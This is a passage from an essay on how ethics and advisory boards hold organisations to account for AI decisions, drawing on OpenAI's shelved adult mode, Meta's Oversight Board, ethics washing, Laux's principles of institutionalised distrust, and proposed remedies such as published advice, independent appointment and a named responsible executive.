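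The worry about minors was well founded. At one point OpenAI's software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which could have let up to 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly underage users into adult mode. But the company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that it continued the work.

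OpenAI did not follow the council's advice in January, but by late March its decision matched what the council wanted. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and planned long-term research on its effects. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, still gave no launch date.

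Reports differ on why OpenAI delayed and then dropped ChatGPT's adult mode. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* links an earlier delay to the advisers' warnings, while Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes the final decision to employees and investors. The Next Web's coverage suggests the investors may have been decisive, since some saw little profit in a feature that could damage the company's reputation. Engineers were also struggling to produce explicit text without illegal scenarios. The advisers may have supplied arguments that other opponents then used, but these reports don't establish that their advice changed the outcome.

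OpenAI similarly promised in an earlier announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". By Bovens's definition, OpenAI would have to be accountable to somebody. The council can question the company but can't penalise it, and the public learned of the council's objection from the press. Investors can withhold money, and courts can award damages. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

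### Binding decisions at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board has more power than any of these bodies, but over a much narrower subject. It decides whether individual posts on Facebook and Instagram should stay up, and Meta has agreed to carry out its decisions unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

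In the board's best-known case, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the board to review the suspension. The board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. In May the board upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length, which had no basis in Facebook's rules. It objected that by imposing such a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board, "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities". It gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

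In this case, Facebook had to explain itself in part, and a forum it could not overrule passed judgement. The consequence was modest, but Facebook had to make a decision it had tried to hand to someone else.

An Oversight Board ruling on one post can't settle how Meta's software ranks millions of others, or whether the company should launch an AI companion for teenagers. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. The board later criticised the change as hasty but had no power to reverse it. A company may find it easy to accept binding decisions that don't affect its products or strategy.

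### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company advertises a concern for ethics without changing what it does. An advisory board suits this purpose well because its members lend the company their good names, and legislators may conclude that the industry is already regulating itself. Critics have accused even the Oversight Board of ethics washing, saying that it avoids controversial decisions and measures its success badly.

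The charge is hard to prove because it concerns a company's motives. It is more practical to ask whether the company has ever given up something it wanted because its board objected. Axon did so with facial recognition in 2019 but not with the drones in 2022, which suggests that the same board can be a real check at one time and exist only for show later.

Defenders of advisory boards reply that the advice creates a record, and that ignoring it has consequences. In Zurich, the committee's opinion showed outsiders that the researchers had known about the problem with the platform's rules. If OpenAI had launched its adult mode and a teenager had been harmed, the family's lawyers could have cited the council's warning as evidence that the company knew of the risk. A company that had never asked for advice could more easily claim it had not known of the risk.

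This reply is convincing only if the advice becomes public. The Zurich committee's opinion became public after the moderators had exposed the experiment, too late to help anyone who took part. The risk of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to keep its board's advice oral, or to ask only about subjects on which it expects to agree with the board. Advisory boards can therefore make bad decisions riskier for a company, but the company can limit much of that risk if it controls the record.

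### How a review becomes an excuse

A review can protect the people who ignored it. The Zurich researchers described their study as approved by the ethics committee, although the committee had advised them to follow rules they then broke. A reader who saw only the word "approved" would have thought the study was safer than it was.

An approval given in good faith can also become an excuse once circumstances change. Suppose a benefits office's ethics board approves the software on the understanding that every flag will get a 45-minute check. A year later one caseworker has left, checks take seven minutes, and an honest claimant loses their home. The manager says the ethics board approved the software, and the board replies that it approved a different arrangement. The remaining caseworker, who had the file and the power to override the flag, is the easiest person to blame, as the detective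 was in Detroit.

Checks can also weaken one another. Engineers may leave a hard question to the ethics board, whose members assume the auditor has dealt with it. Everyone may have acted in good faith, so it is difficult to say afterwards whose mistake it was.

### Laux's case for organised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, would start from the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, because they lack the competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies have long treated officials this way. Voters don't have to trust a minister's character, because the minister's term will end and a court can strike down an unlawful decision. Laux draws six principles from this tradition. He applies them to people who oversee AI systems, but an ethics board could follow them too:

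- **Justification.** Members give reasons for their decisions.
- **Periodic mandates.** Their terms end, so that a poor reviewer doesn't stay for good.
- **Collective decisions.** No member decides alone.
- **Limited competence.** Each body has only the powers that its task requires.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** Someone can challenge a decision before a court or a similar body.
- **Transparency.** Outsiders can see how the board reached its decision.

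These principles work without anyone knowing in advance which reviewer will fail, but only if the reviewers don't all fail together. Suppose each of three members has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all rely on the same misleading application, the chance could be as high as 30%, in which case the second and third members add nothing. A board therefore needs some information that doesn't come from the applicant, such as a conversation with the moderators of the forum that the researchers want to study.

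The principles can also conflict. Fixed terms make members easier to replace, but if the company decides who gets a second term, a member who wants one has a reason to please the company. Collective decisions reduce individual error but make it harder to hold any one person responsible.

### Remedies for weak review

The simplest remedy is to publish the board's advice and require the organisation to reply in writing. The reply should state what the organisation will change and when, and what it rejects and why. Meta's 60-day rule is a working example. West Midlands Police had a committee that published its advice, but there was no public record of whether the force had followed each recommendation. Companies will object that the advice may contain trade secrets. They could redact these or delay publication, as long as someone independent checks the redactions. An organisation with a duty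 to respond could still reject good advice, but it would have to give its reasons.

A review board's independence depends on who appoints and pays its members. A company could let a professional body choose some members and, as Meta does, put the board's funding in a trust years in advance. The board also needs a fixed term that the company can't cut short, even if all its members are outsiders. Google's council consisted entirely of outsiders, and Google still closed it when it wanted to.

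Protocols for technical assessment already include some of the necessary terms. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI's well-being council could use similar terms, above all a right to publish.

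People who disagree also need protection. Board members should be able to publish a minority opinion, so that they don't have to resign to be heard, and the company should not be able to stop them from discussing advice it has rejected. Protecting employees matters at least as much, because they see what the company does after the board meets. OpenAI's staff were among those who objected to the adult mode, and a company that punished such objections would soon stop hearing them.

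Appeals should be heard by people who had no part in the first decision, but the complaint from Reddit's moderators apparently wasn't. People affected by a project should also have the right to appeal, which China's Measures give only to the applicant. To prevent endless delay, the appeal body could refuse complaints that contain no new facts or arguments.

Finally, one named executive should receive the advice, make the decision and sign it. Financial regulators have moved in this direction by asking firms to make someone responsible for a whole AI process. A statement that "the company" is responsible doesn't tell a claimant or a journalist whom to question. The executive won't be at fault for every failure, so the organisation also needs records that show where the mistake occurred. In the benefits office, they might be used like this:

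| What went wrong | Who should answer first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The office rejected the board's advice, and claimants missed their rent | The executive who signed the decision | The advice and the written reply |
| Managers promised 45-minute checks that they knew they couldn't staff | The managers who wrote the plan | The plan and the staffing budget |
| The board never compared the caseworkers' hours with the number of flags | The board members and whoever appoints them | The board's minutes |
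| The office cut staff after the board's approval | The executive who agreed to the cut | Staffing records and the override log |
| The software caused a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | The executive, who has to stop the harm and compensate people | Complaints and incident reports |

The executive must have the power to delay a launch, hire caseworkers or switch the software off. If the office gives the title to a junior manager without these powers, that person can be blamed for problems they had no way to fix.
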